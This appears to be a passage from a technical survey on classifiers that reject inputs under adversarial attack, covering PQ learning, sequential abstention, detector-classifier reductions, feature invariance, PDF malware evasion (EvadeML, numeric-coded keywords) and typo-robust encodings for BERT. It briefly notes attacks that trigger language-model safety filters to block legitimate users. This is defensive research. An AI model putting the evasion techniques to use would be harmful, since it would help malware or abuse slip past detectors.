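The true rule f belongs to C and agrees with h on every training example. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the accepted test inputs, f would qualify in step 2 and the algorithm would continue. So when the algorithm stops, h is wrong on at most a share ε of the accepted inputs, whatever the test inputs are.

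The algorithm never rejects a training example, because h and every c agree on all of them. A few classifiers from C determine the region of accepted inputs. If C is not too rich, a region determined this way that contains all n training examples also contains most new inputs from the same source. The measure of richness is the VC dimension d, the largest number of points that classifiers in C can label in every possible way. For intervals, d is 2, because intervals can label two points in all four ways but cannot label three points positive, negative, positive from left to right.

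With ε chosen to balance the two, both the error rate and the rejection rate are at most

√((2d/n) · log₂(2n)) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ).

This limit holds against an attacker who has seen the training data, h, f and the code, and who replaces any number of ordinary test inputs with others. The error rate is then measured on the altered batch and the rejection rate on the original one. For classifiers that are intervals, the limits on both rates at 99% confidence are 7.6% with 10,000 examples and 0.9% with a million. For linear classifiers on 512 numbers, d is 513, and a limit of 5% requires about 10 million training examples and as many test inputs. Ordinary learning needs far fewer, because its error falls in proportion to d/n rather than to the square root of d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes the square root is unavoidable.

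Label noise also weakens the guarantee. If the best classifier in C is wrong on 2% of inputs, no learner can guarantee that both the error rate and the rejection rate are below 5%.

### What the test inputs are needed for

Rejectron needs test inputs, though not their labels. Its guarantee covers the batch it has examined and, in the PQ version, future inputs from the same distribution Q. If the attacker changes tactics afterwards, the learner needs a new batch and must choose its rejections again. A system that must answer immediately can run the algorithm only in retrospect, for example once a day to flag images for inspection.

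Goldwasser and colleagues also describe URejectron, which chooses which inputs to reject without using training labels. It searches for pairs of classifiers that agree on the training data but disagree on many test inputs. URejectron works with any separately trained classifier, including one with many classes, but it may reject more than necessary.

Experiments tested a simplified version of the method on eight handwritten lower-case letters. This version trains a program to tell training inputs from test inputs and rejects whatever clearly looks like a test input. In one test, half the inputs were ordinary letters and the other half were thousands of copies of a few letters that the classifier got wrong, each with one pixel slightly changed. In another, half the inputs were capital letters. With a suitable threshold, the method had a low error rate on the test inputs and rejected few ordinary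 letters in both tests.

SelectiveNet, a neural network trained to reject inputs without seeing the test inputs, had an error rate of only 0.81% on the capitals but a reported 76.78% on the repeated letters. The second figure is too high to cover that whole test set, since half of it was ordinary letters, on which SelectiveNet's error rate was 0.02%. It probably describes the copies alone. The simplified method lacks a proof because the theorem concerns the full algorithm, which searches C exactly.

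### Faster algorithms

Step 2 of Rejectron requires the best fit to a dataset that may have no perfect fit, which is much harder to compute than a fit to noiseless labels. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, instead use a "reliable" learner, which has to tolerate noise in only one of the two classes. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, runs in polynomial time if the reliable learner does. They also prove that PQ learning and reliable learning are equivalent, so an efficient PQ learner for a class would also give an efficient reliable learner for it.

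Later algorithms learn halfspaces, classifiers whose decision boundary is a plane. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives an efficient PQ learner for planes through the origin. For general planes, it gives the first PQ learner that runs in time polynomial in the number of features d at any fixed error rate ε. The exponent grows with log(1/ε), so the running time rises quickly as ε shrinks. Both learners require noiseless labels and training data from a standard Gaussian distribution, but the test inputs can be arbitrary.

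An easier task is to accept or reject the test set as a whole. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to turn a learner for this task into a PQ learner. The method divides the inputs into regions, runs the whole-set learner in each and rejects only the regions that learner rejects. The paper also gives an algorithm for halfspaces that works for any training distribution but needs queries (requests for extra labels).

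### Answering one input at a time

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) considers inputs that arrive one at a time over T rounds instead of in a batch. In each round, the attacker either inserts an input of its choice or lets through an ordinary one drawn from a fixed distribution. The learner answers or rejects, then sees the true class. Every wrong answer counts as a mistake, but a rejection counts against the learner only if the input was ordinary.

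Suppose points on a line are positive if they lie above an unknown threshold. If the learner cannot reject inputs, an attacker can always send the midpoint of the interval where the threshold may still lie. If the threshold is random, the learner will be wrong half the time, however long the game lasts.

When the learner can reject inputs, the outcome depends on whether it knows the distribution of ordinary inputs. If it does, it can calculate the probability p that an ordinary input falls in the uncertain stretch. *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) combines this and similar probabilities into one measure of the remaining uncertainty, which for a threshold is 1 + βp. The learner calculates what the measure would become if each possible answer were correct. If it would stay high in both cases,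 the learner rejects the input. Otherwise, it gives the answer that would leave the measure higher if correct, so every mistake reduces the measure by at least a quarter.

When the threshold uses β = T, the learner rejects an input only if p is at most 1/T, so it almost never rejects ordinary inputs. Over a million rounds, it makes at most 48 mistakes and rejects at most two ordinary inputs on average, however many inputs the attacker inserts.

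The table compares results for classes of VC dimension d, leaving out constants. The rows for an unknown distribution use settings that balance mistakes against rejections.

| Distribution of ordinary inputs | Year | Mistakes | Ordinary inputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 2023 | d² log T | d |
| Known | 2026 | d log T | 2 |
| Unknown | February 2026 | T^(3/4) | d² T^(3/4), times a logarithmic factor |
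| Unknown | November 2026 | √(dT) | √(dT) |

Yu and Blanchard (2026), in *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions*, gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension when the distribution is unknown. For d = 1 and a million rounds, T^(3/4) is about 31,600, while the newer √T bound is 1,000. Blanchard and colleagues prove that no learner can do better than √(dT) on both counts for every class, up to a constant factor. Not knowing the distribution of ordinary inputs therefore makes the best achievable guarantee much weaker, because the learner cannot tell whether a cluster of strange inputs came from the attacker.

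The results for an unknown distribution assume that the attacker fixes all the inserted inputs in advance. For attackers who react to the learner's answers, the guarantees cover only certain classes, such as linear classifiers, and are much weaker. With p features and T rounds, one term in the bound of Blanchard and colleagues is p⁵ log⁵ T. For two features and a million rounds, that term is about 16 million, which is more than the number of rounds.

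The learner also needs the true class after each round, or at least after each answer it gives. A processor that predicts which way a program will branch, one of the examples in the 2026 paper, always gets the correct answer soon afterwards, but a malware detector may not.

### Correct answers or unchanged answers

A GloRo Net's guarantee can hold even when its answer is wrong, whereas PQ and sequential learners limit the number of wrong answers. In the repeated-letters example, each copy differed from a misclassified original in one pixel, by at most 4 of 256 brightness levels, an ℓ2 distance of about 0.016. If a GloRo Net misclassified the original and certified it at radius 0.3, it would give every copy the same wrong class without violating its guarantee. If the copies made up more than a share ε of the batch, Rejectron would have to reject them or classify them correctly.

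Rejectron's guarantee limits errors across a batch but does not cover any particular answer. Rejectron may accept an input whose class changes after a tiny alteration. With an error limit of 1% and a batch of a million messages, the guarantee allows up to 10,000 wrong answers, and all of them could be on the malicious messages that the attacker most wanted to get through.

Unlike stability, correctness can only be guaranteed with an assumption about the true rule. For example, positive training examples at 3 and 5 show that 4 is positive only because we assume the true rule is an interval. For large neural networks, the class C is so rich that d can exceed the number of training examples, in which case the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing. The nearest-neighbour rule also limits wrong answers, but only for inputs whose r is well above τ, and r is unknown for a new input because it depends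 on the true class.

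## What rejection costs

A classifier that rejects every input satisfies any stability guarantee but is useless, so a guarantee means little without the classifier's rejection rate. But an attacker can often raise that rate.

### Every extra rejection has a price

In *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021) study a two-class classifier with a fixed decision boundary. They measure nominal error, the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier rejects or gets wrong, and adversarial error, the share of altered inputs that it accepts and gets wrong. Rejecting everything makes the nominal error 100% and the adversarial error zero.

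Enlarging the reject region provably raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error. Suppose the region grows by a small piece. The nominal error rises because unaltered inputs in that piece that the classifier used to get right now count as errors, while those it got wrong already did. The adversarial error falls because altered inputs in the piece that the classifier used to get wrong no longer count as errors. All other inputs count as they did before.

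In their example, the inputs of the two classes follow exponential distributions with rates 1.5 and 0.5, and an attack shifts these rates to 1.2 and 0.7. With the boundary at 1.10 and no rejection, the nominal error is 31% and the adversarial error is 40%. If the classifier rejects everything between 0.8 and 1.4, the nominal error rises to 40% and the adversarial error falls to 31%.

The theorem assumes that each piece added to the reject region contains some ordinary inputs that the classifier gets right and some altered inputs that it gets wrong. If a piece contains no ordinary inputs, rejecting it does not reduce accuracy on them. The theorem also keeps the boundary fixed, and Al Makdah and colleagues leave open whether moving the boundary and the reject region together would give a better trade-off.

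An experiment on MNIST's ten classes tested the result with four classifiers, each trained under a different limit on its Lipschitz constant. The classifiers rejected images when their confidence was below a threshold, and the attack changed each pixel by up to 0.3. Raising the threshold increased the nominal error and reduced the adversarial error for all four. The classifier with the loosest limit rejected about 10% of images at a threshold of 0.95, and the share rose steeply to 100% above that. For the classifier with the tightest limit, the share rose almost evenly as the threshold went from 0.5 to 1.

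### Rejecting near the boundary, or learning to reject

Laidlaw and Feizi (2019) made an early attempt to improve this trade-off in *Playing it Safe*. They count an adversarial error whenever any change within ε leads to a wrong answer that the classifier accepts. Their baseline takes a network trained to resist attacks and rejects every input within distance γ of its decision boundary.

Let F(r) be the share of inputs whose distance to the boundary is less than r, counting the distance as negative for misclassified inputs. The baseline's nominal error is F(γ). Its adversarial error is at most F(ε − γ), because an attacker must push an input γ past the boundary to get a wrong answer accepted, and cannot do so if the input starts more than ε − γ from the boundary.

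Finding the exact distance from an input to a network's decision boundary is usually infeasible, so the baseline attacks each arriving input and rejects it if the attack changes its predicted class. This is slow, and it doesn't guarantee that accepted inputs are stable, because an attack can fail even when a successful one exists.

Their alternative, CARL, trains one network with ⊥ as an extra class. Training penalises the network on an altered image only if neither the correct class nor ⊥ has a high probability. A weight λ sets how much this penalty counts. The table shows some CIFAR-10 results for changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value.

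| Method | Correct | Rejected | Wrong | Wrong under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, γ = 0 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Baseline, γ = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Baseline, γ = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| CARL, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| CARL, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

At similar error rates under attack, CARL classified 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points more ordinary images correctly, and it needs only one run of the network per image. The baseline may be weaker than it looks, because Laidlaw and Feizi tested the baseline with only one attack and CARL with six.

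Whether such rejection rates are acceptable depends on how bad a rejection is compared with a wrong answer. *ATRO* (2020), another method for training classifiers that can reject, assigns a loss of 1 to a wrong answer and a fixed loss c to a rejection. If c is zero, the classifier can reject everything without penalty. In a two-class problem, if c is 1/2 or more, there is no reason to reject, because guessing is wrong at most half the time. For values of c between 0 and 1/2, rejecting gives a lower expected loss when the chance of a wrong answer exceeds c.

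Suppose a company classifies 10,000 images a day with the baseline. A wrong answer costs $10, and a human reviewer, who is always right, costs $2 per rejected image.

| γ | Reviews | Wrong answers | Daily cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,290 | $22,900 |
| 4/255 | 3,010 | 700 | $13,020 |
| 8/255 | 4,770 | 260 | $12,140 |

Widening the band from 4/255 to 8/255 adds 1,760 reviews and prevents 440 wrong answers, or four reviews per mistake prevented. This saves money only if a review costs less than $2.50. At $3 per review, the total cost is $16,030 with the narrower band and $16,910 with the wider one.

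*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) studies one-feature classifiers facing people who alter their data to get the answer they want. Whatever a rejection costs, the option to reject never leaves the decision-maker worse off if they use it optimally, because they can choose never to reject. This guarantee doesn't cover a company that sets its threshold before an attack.

### Rejecting at ε is nearly as hard as classifying at ε/2

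Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting altered inputs is closely linked to classifying them correctly, though many researchers had expected detection to be much easier. A detector here is a classifier that can reject an input by outputting ⊥. It is robust for an input at radius ε if it classifies the unaltered input correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered version within ε.

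Any such detector can be turned into an ordinary classifier, one that never rejects, which is at least as robust at radius ε/2:

1. Run the detector on the input, which an attacker may have altered. If it gives a class, return that class.
2. If it outputs ⊥, search for an accepted input within ε/2 and return that input's class. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the detector is robust for the original input x, and the attacker moved x by at most ε/2. The search always finds an accepted input, because x is within ε/2 of the perturbed input and the detector accepts x. Any accepted input it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, so the detector classifies it correctly.

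The one-feature classifier from the beginning, for example, rejects everything from about 0.645 to 0.745. If an attacker moves an input from 0.76 to 0.71, the classifier rejects it. The accepted inputs within 0.05 of 0.71 all lie between 0.745 and 0.76, in class 1, so the search recovers the original answer. The same rule holds for error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

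With one feature, the search is trivial. For a CIFAR-10 image, the search covers changes to 3,072 values, and no efficient method is certain to find a point that a neural network accepts. The new classifier is therefore impractical, but it needs no more training data than the detector, and Tramèr argues that data, not computing power, limits robust classifiers. For example, training against attacks already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but far less on new images.

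A detector with very strong results therefore implies a breakthrough in classification, even if the resulting classifier is slow to run. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the results reported for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One paper reported at least 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 2.9, with rejection allowed. This implies a classifier with at least 75% accuracy at a radius of 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Another paper reported robustness on handwritten digits at a radius of 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace one digit with another.

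Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not attacks aimed at the detector. The reduction is a good reason to try stronger attacks, though it does not disprove the claims about these detectors, since unlimited computing power might make robust classification easier.

The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects every input within ε/2 of a point it classifies differently. A certifier can do this efficiently, though it rejects some inputs unnecessarily. GloRo Nets do this when they use ε/2 in the reject score. LipNeXt's verified robust accuracy of 81.7% on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 therefore also holds at 72/255, if rejecting altered images counts as success.

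### Forcing a classifier to reject

An attacker may want a classifier to reject inputs. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes an "underconfidence attack", which makes a system so unsure that its operators disregard its answers. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) shows that attackers can trigger the safety filters of language models to block legitimate users' requests. If rejected inputs go to human reviewers, an attacker can also overload the reviewers, leaving them less time for the inputs that matter.

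*Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2025) studies systems in which a trained router sends each input either to a model or to one of several experts. If an expert is paid per case and shares the fees with an attacker, the attacker could profit by altering inputs so that the router sends that expert more of them.

In a simulation with three experts on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of photographs in 100 classes, small changes to the images cut the system's accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2% by sending them to the wrong place. Changes that steered every image to the weakest expert cut it to 13.4%. With a router trained to resist such changes, accuracy was 49.8% under the first attack and 64.8% under the second, but accuracy without attacks was 67.0%, 5.8 points lower than with the original router. The experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't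 show how much extra work the experts would receive.

Certificates can limit how many rejections an attacker can force with small changes. Moving an input by some distance shortens its Lipschitz-certified radius by at most that distance. If a system rejects images certified for less than 36/255, it still accepts an image certified at 108/255 after any change of up to 72/255. LipNeXt certifies correct answers for 55.8% of CIFAR-10 test images at 108/255, so an attacker limited to changes of 72/255 could make LipNeXt with this rejection rule reject at most 44.2% of the test images.

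No such limit on rejections exists for an attacker who can submit anything. Most of the CARL networks correctly rejected all or nearly all images of pure noise, which an attacker can easily generate. For the same reason, PQ learning limits rejections only for ordinary inputs. The operator has to handle large numbers of strange inputs in some other way, for example by limiting how many each user can submit.

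### Charging more for rejecting small changes

Tramèr's definition doesn't penalise a detector for rejecting a slightly changed image, even one it could easily have classified. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) that such rejections can cause practical problems. If a self-driving car rejects a slightly altered speed limit sign, a person may have to step in.

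CCAT, a 2020 method, rejects inputs on which a specially trained network has low confidence. On MNIST, it rejects only 1.82% of unaltered digits. But for 99.30% of the test digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1, can make CCAT reject the digit.

Suppose a company reads 10,000 scanned digits a day with this system and pays $2 to review each rejected scan. Normally it reviews 182 scans a day, for $364. An attacker who can alter every scan could raise that to about 9,930 reviews, or $19,860. An attacker who can alter one scan in ten could raise it to about 1,157 reviews, more than six times the normal number.

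In the stratified definition, the penalty for rejecting an input depends on how far the attacker moved it. Rejecting an unaltered input has a penalty of 1, the same as a wrong answer, and the penalty for rejection never increases as the change grows. In the simplest version, the penalty for rejection is 1 for changes of up to αε, where α is between 0 and 1, and 0 for larger changes. The loss on an input is the largest penalty the attacker can cause with a change of up to ε.

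Their main theorem, for two classes, starts from an ordinary classifier and rejects everything within δε of its boundary. The resulting loss is at most the share of inputs on which the ordinary classifier fails at radius

max{(α + δ)ε, (1 − δ)ε}.

To cause a costly rejection, the attacker must move an input at most αε and bring it within δε of the boundary, so the input must start within (α + δ)ε of the boundary. To get a wrong answer accepted, the attacker must move the input at most ε and push it δε past the boundary, so it must start within (1 − δ)ε.

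The best choice is δ = (1 − α)/2, which makes both terms equal to (1 + α)ε/2. If rejecting altered inputs carries no penalty (α = 0), the classifier needs to be robust only at ε/2, as in Tramèr's result. If rejections are penalized for changes of up to half of ε (α = 1/2), it needs to be robust at 3ε/4. If they are always penalized (α = 1), it needs to be robust at the full ε, and rejection doesn't help. Chen and colleagues show that no better bound is possible for some problems.

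Their practical method, CPR, searches near each input for a point that the classifier labels differently, and rejects the input if it finds one. On CIFAR-10, it searches within about 1.4/255 of each image, a distance chosen so that CPR rejects about 5% of the ordinary images it would otherwise classify correctly. The table compares CPR with CCAT and with rejecting low-confidence answers from a network trained with TRADES, a standard method for resisting attacks. The CPR figures also use a TRADES-trained network. Lower figures are better.

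| Benchmark and ℓ∞ radius | Method | Loss if rejecting altered inputs is free | Loss if changes up to 5% of the radius are costly | Loss if the cost falls gradually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 | 0.945 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | Low confidence | 0.060 | 0.061 | 0.075 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | CPR | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.130 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | CCAT | 0.245 | 0.994 | 0.955 |
| MNIST, 0.4 | Low confidence | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
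| MNIST, 0.4 | CPR | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.208 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Low confidence | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CPR | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.438 |

CPR did best except on MNIST at 0.3 with a gradually falling rejection penalty. There it rejected many heavily altered digits that the low-confidence rule accepted and classified correctly. All these losses were measured with attacks on 1,000 images, so the true losses may be higher.

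The stratified definition suits the car better than the review queue. A reviewer takes about as long over a heavily altered scan as over a slightly altered one, so an attacker can flood reviewers with heavily altered scans, yet the definition assigns little or no loss to rejecting them.

### Counting rejections in a test

CCAT's loss at radius 0.4 was either 0.245 or 0.994, depending only on how an evaluation counts rejections. The main conventions are:

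| Convention | Rejecting an unaltered input | Rejecting a slightly altered input | Rejecting a heavily altered input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard robust error | error | error | error |
| Robust error with detection | error | free | free |
| Stratified loss | error | costly | cheap or free |

No single way of scoring rejections suits every system, so an evaluation is most useful if it reports each outcome separately. For unaltered inputs, these are the shares classified correctly, classified wrongly and rejected. For attacks, they are the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified without rejection and the share that an attacker can force into rejection, each with its perturbation radius.

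Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, measured how well confidence thresholds work under attack. They trained networks with several leading methods and attacked them on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. The network trained with IKL-AT classified about 55% of the attacked images correctly, but with the threshold set for a 5% error rate, it could accept only 23% of them. The TRADES-AWP network classified about 52% correctly but could accept 26%, and a network trained with a third method could accept 18%. Higher accuracy under attack did not lead to better rejection, because the networks often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

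Their own training method keeps both a network's predicted class and its confidence stable under attack. Its accuracy, averaged over ordinary and attacked images, was 71.8%, compared with 70.3% for the best earlier method. The share of images accepted and misclassified, averaged over all rejection rates, fell from 7.7% to 6.5%. The attack they used, AutoAttack, searches for misclassified inputs without taking the rejection threshold into account. An attacker who also aimed for high confidence could probably do more damage.

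Some rejections can be avoided with more computation. Randomized smoothing rejects an input when the votes from its noisy runs are too close to identify a clear winner. *Robust Privacy* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a classifier that identifies high-risk patients from insurance records. With 1,000 runs per input, raising the noise tenfold increased the median certified radius from 4.15 to 13.10, but the rejection rate rose from 0.09% to 8.12% and accuracy fell from 99.84% to 81.95%. At the highest noise level, using 5,000 runs took five times the computation but cut the rejection rate to 3.63% and raised accuracy to 84.21%.

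## Ignoring attackable features altogether

An attacker cannot change a classifier's answer through features that the classifier does not use. Dropping attackable features therefore removes the need for a radius, a confidence threshold or a reject class. However, it lowers accuracy, and it can also lead to wrong answers if changing the dropped features changes the true class.

### Exact invariance

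Split every input into two parts: h, the features an attacker cannot change, and a, the attackable ones. A classifier F is exactly invariant to the attackable features if, for every h and for all a and a′,

F(h, a) = F(h, a′).

The definition puts no limit on how far a′ may be from a.

Any such classifier is a function of h alone. To prove this, pick a fixed value a₀ for the attackable features, such as all zeros, and define G(h) = F(h, a₀). Invariance gives F(h, a) = F(h, a₀) = G(h) for every a, so G gives the same output as F without using a. Conversely, every function of h alone is invariant because it does not depend on a.

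A developer can make a classifier exactly invariant to the attackable features by deleting them and training any model on the rest. Nobody needs to verify this invariance, however large the model is. Two inputs that differ only in the deleted features reach the model as the same numbers, so rounding errors don't break the invariance either, as long as the hardware processes both inputs in the same way.

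To make a classifier invariant to an attacker's change, the developer must delete every feature that the change affects. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) point out in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* that adding a harmless object to a PDF file also makes the file larger. A detector that ignores the object but uses the file size is not invariant to the addition.

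### Chains of permitted changes

The proof that no useful classifier is robust everywhere does not apply here, because a walk that changes only a leaves h fixed. If other kinds of change are permitted, it can still be impossible for a useful classifier to be robust everywhere.

*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) describes constraints on an attacker as a set of pairs of inputs. A classifier that must give both inputs in every pair the same answer must also give the same answer to all inputs connected by a chain of pairs. For example, if x₁ is paired with x₂ and x₂ with x₃, then x₁ and x₃ must share an answer, even if no single permitted change leads from one to the other. The classifier can therefore give no more distinct answers than there are connected groups of inputs.

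Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible inputs. If an attacker can set three particular features to anything, these inputs form 128 groups of eight, and a robust classifier can choose an answer for each group. If the attacker can instead change any one feature, but only one, then at most ten such changes connect any two inputs. All 1,024 inputs form a single group, and a robust classifier must give them all the same answer. The second attacker can change fewer features at once, but no useful classifier is robust to it.

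A classifier whose answer never changes under small changes to an attackable feature must ignore that feature completely, because many small steps can cover the feature's whole range. Classifiers can use the feature only if the requirement is weaker, such as a limit on how far, or in which direction, the feature can move the score.

### The price in accuracy

Suppose half of a detector's inputs are malicious and half are benign. A hard-to-change feature indicates the right class for 80% of inputs, and an attackable feature does so for 95%. Within each class, the two features' errors are independent.

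| Hard-to-change feature | Attackable feature | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 76% |
| wrong | right | 19% |
| right | wrong | 4% |
| wrong | wrong | 1% |

When the attackable feature and the hard-to-change feature disagree, the attackable one is right in 19 of 23 cases, so the most accurate classifier always follows it and scores 95%. An attacker who can set this feature to the wrong value for every input reduces the score to 0%. If the attacker alters only the malicious inputs, the classifier misses all of them and its overall accuracy is 47.5%. The best invariant classifier follows the hard-to-change feature and scores 80% with or without an attack.

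In this example, the invariant classifier is 80% accurate when nobody attacks, compared with 95% for the ordinary classifier. If attackers alter a share q of the inputs, the ordinary classifier's accuracy is 95% × (1 − q), which falls below 80% when q exceeds about 16%. For a malware detector, this break-even share is lower if missing a malicious file is worse than a false alarm.

The developer has to retrain the classifier after deleting the attackable feature. Holding that feature constant in the original classifier would also make its output invariant to changes in the feature, but the original classifier relies on that feature, so it would give every input the same answer and its accuracy would be 50%.

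The more features the attacker cannot reach, the less accuracy a classifier loses by ignoring the rest. With three independent features that are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time, and with five it is right 94.2% of the time. Chandrasekaran and colleagues make a similar calculation for many weak features. Suppose each feature averages 0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. One such feature indicates the right class 69% of the time, but the average of 36 does so 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 1 can make each class look like the other. If the attacker cannot reach 36 of the features, a classifier that uses only those is still right 99.9% of the time.

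### Dropping the wrong features

Developers often drop features to save computing time or to prevent a model from fitting noise. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020) warn in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* that this can make a classifier easier to evade. Suppose spam messages usually contain ten telltale words. If a filter flags any message with at least five of them, a spammer must misspell six to get through. If the developer keeps only two of the words and flags any message that contains either, the filter may be just as accurate on ordinary mail, but the spammer needs to misspell only two. An attack is guaranteed not to change the classifier's output only if the developer drops every feature the attacker can change.

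Zhang and colleagues propose choosing the features that maximise G + λS, where G is accuracy on ordinary data, S is the average number of changes a malicious example needs to evade detection, and λ sets the balance between them. The method adds or removes one feature at a time, retraining the classifier and simulating attacks to compare the options. This makes evasion harder, but S is an average over known examples, so it gives no guarantee for any particular file.

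### Conserved features in PDF malware

Tong and colleagues looked for features that malware authors cannot change. They studied SL2013, a detector that reads 6,087 yes-or-no features of a PDF file, each recording whether the file's internal tree of objects contains a certain path. Their main attack, EvadeML, repeatedly inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious file. It runs the altered versions in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, to check that they still do harm. EvadeML got 84 of 100 malicious files past SL2013.

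Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if an attacker cannot change it on its own without breaking the file's malicious function. They found eight such features for SL2013, including the path to a script that runs when someone opens the file. A standard statistical method, set to keep the eight most useful features, picked only three of the conserved ones, and the resulting classifier was easy to evade. Many features that correlate with malware, such as a missing author name, are present only because the attacker was lazy, and are easy to fix.

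They compared several versions of the detector against EvadeML.

| Version of SL2013 | Files that EvadeML failed to get through |
|---|---|
| Original | 16% |
| Retrained on simulated changes to any feature | 62% |
| Retrained on simulated changes to all but the conserved features | 87% |
| Retrained on EvadeML's own output | 96% |
| Reads only the eight conserved features | 100% |

Changing the other 6,079 features never affects the output of the classifier with eight features, but this classifier is much less accurate on ordinary files. When Tong and colleagues set it to raise false alarms on 4% of benign files, it missed 11% of malicious ones. At that rate, a company that scans 100,000 harmless PDFs a day would get 4,000 false alarms. A one-feature rule that flags every file containing JavaScript missed 14% of malicious files at the same false-alarm rate.

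The guarantee also fails if attackers can change the features that were supposed to be conserved. One earlier attack got a substantial share of files past the eight-feature classifier by hiding a malicious script in a benign file, at a place in the tree that SL2013 does not check. Tong and colleagues also wrote an attack on PDFRate, a detector that looks for particular keywords. The attack spells names such as "JavaScript" in numeric codes, which PDF readers decode but PDFRate did not. A classifier that read only PDFRate's four conserved features caught none of the files. The classifier was still invariant, because it gave equal answers for equal features, but the attack had changed those four features.

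Using conserved features only as a constraint during retraining worked better. The developer trains the detector on simulated attacks that may change every feature except the conserved ones, and the detector still reads all its features. SL2013 retrained this way still ranked a random malicious file above a random benign one more than 99.9% of the time. PDFRate retrained this way stopped 98% of the files with numeric codes, but it has no proof of robustness. Most detectors retrained on EvadeML alone caught nothing against MalGAN, an attack that only adds features.

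### Robust encodings for typos

Text has no separate set of attackable features to delete, because a typo can occur in any word. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a fixed encoder in front of the classifier. The encoder replaces each word with a code, and it gives the same code to words that typos could make indistinguishable. The classifier receives only the codes. If no permitted typo changes any code, the codes serve as h in the proof and the classifier is exactly invariant to those typos.

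The attacker can make one edit in every word: insert, delete or replace a letter, or swap two neighbouring letters. The first and last letters of each word must stay the same. Under these rules, the sentence "the movie was miserable" has more than 431 million possible versions, and an average film review in one of the datasets has about 10⁹⁷.

To build the codes, Jones and colleagues took the 100,000 most frequent English words in a large collection of text, linked any two that can turn into the same typo, and gave each connected group one code. The groups become large because they include words linked only through other words. For example, "at" and "abet" can both become "aet", and "abet" and "about" can both become "abot". All three words therefore share a code, and the classifier cannot tell them apart, although "at" and "about" have no typo in common.

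A second version merges fewer words. It starts with a separate code for each word and merges groups only while this improves a score that rewards stable codes but penalises merging common words. A typo that several words share gets the code of the most frequent one, so "aet" is encoded as "at". A sentence containing "abet" can then have more than one encoding, so the classifier's answer may change. But there are usually few enough possible encodings to run the classifier on all of them. This gives the exact robust accuracy, which is the share of sentences that the classifier gets right under every permitted combination of typos.

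The table shows averages over six language tasks, such as judging film reviews and deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. BERT is a widely used language model from 2018. The typo corrector is a separate network meant to repair each word before it goes into BERT.

| System | Accuracy without typos | Accuracy against a limited search for harmful typos | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
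| BERT | 86.2% | 6.6% | too slow to compute |
| BERT with typo corrector | 78.2% | 35.3% | too slow to compute |
| BERT with one code per connected group | 72.7% | 70.6% | 70.0% |
| BERT with fewer merged words | 76.1% | 73.4% | 71.3% |

With the encodings, BERT loses 10 to 13 points of ordinary accuracy but keeps most of the rest under attack. Even with one code per connected group, robust accuracy is slightly lower than ordinary accuracy, which Jones and colleagues attribute to words outside the 100,000-word vocabulary. When fewer words are merged, 66% of the film reviews still have only one possible encoding, so the classifier's answer to them cannot change. The share is 25% on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

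The encodings work better against an attacker who can only reorder the letters inside a word. This attack cuts unprotected BERT's average accuracy from 86.2% to 15.7%, while BERT with one code per connected group has a robust accuracy of 81.4%. Connected groups stay small because a chain of reorderings never changes which letters a word contains, so "form" and "from" share a code but "at" and "about" do not.

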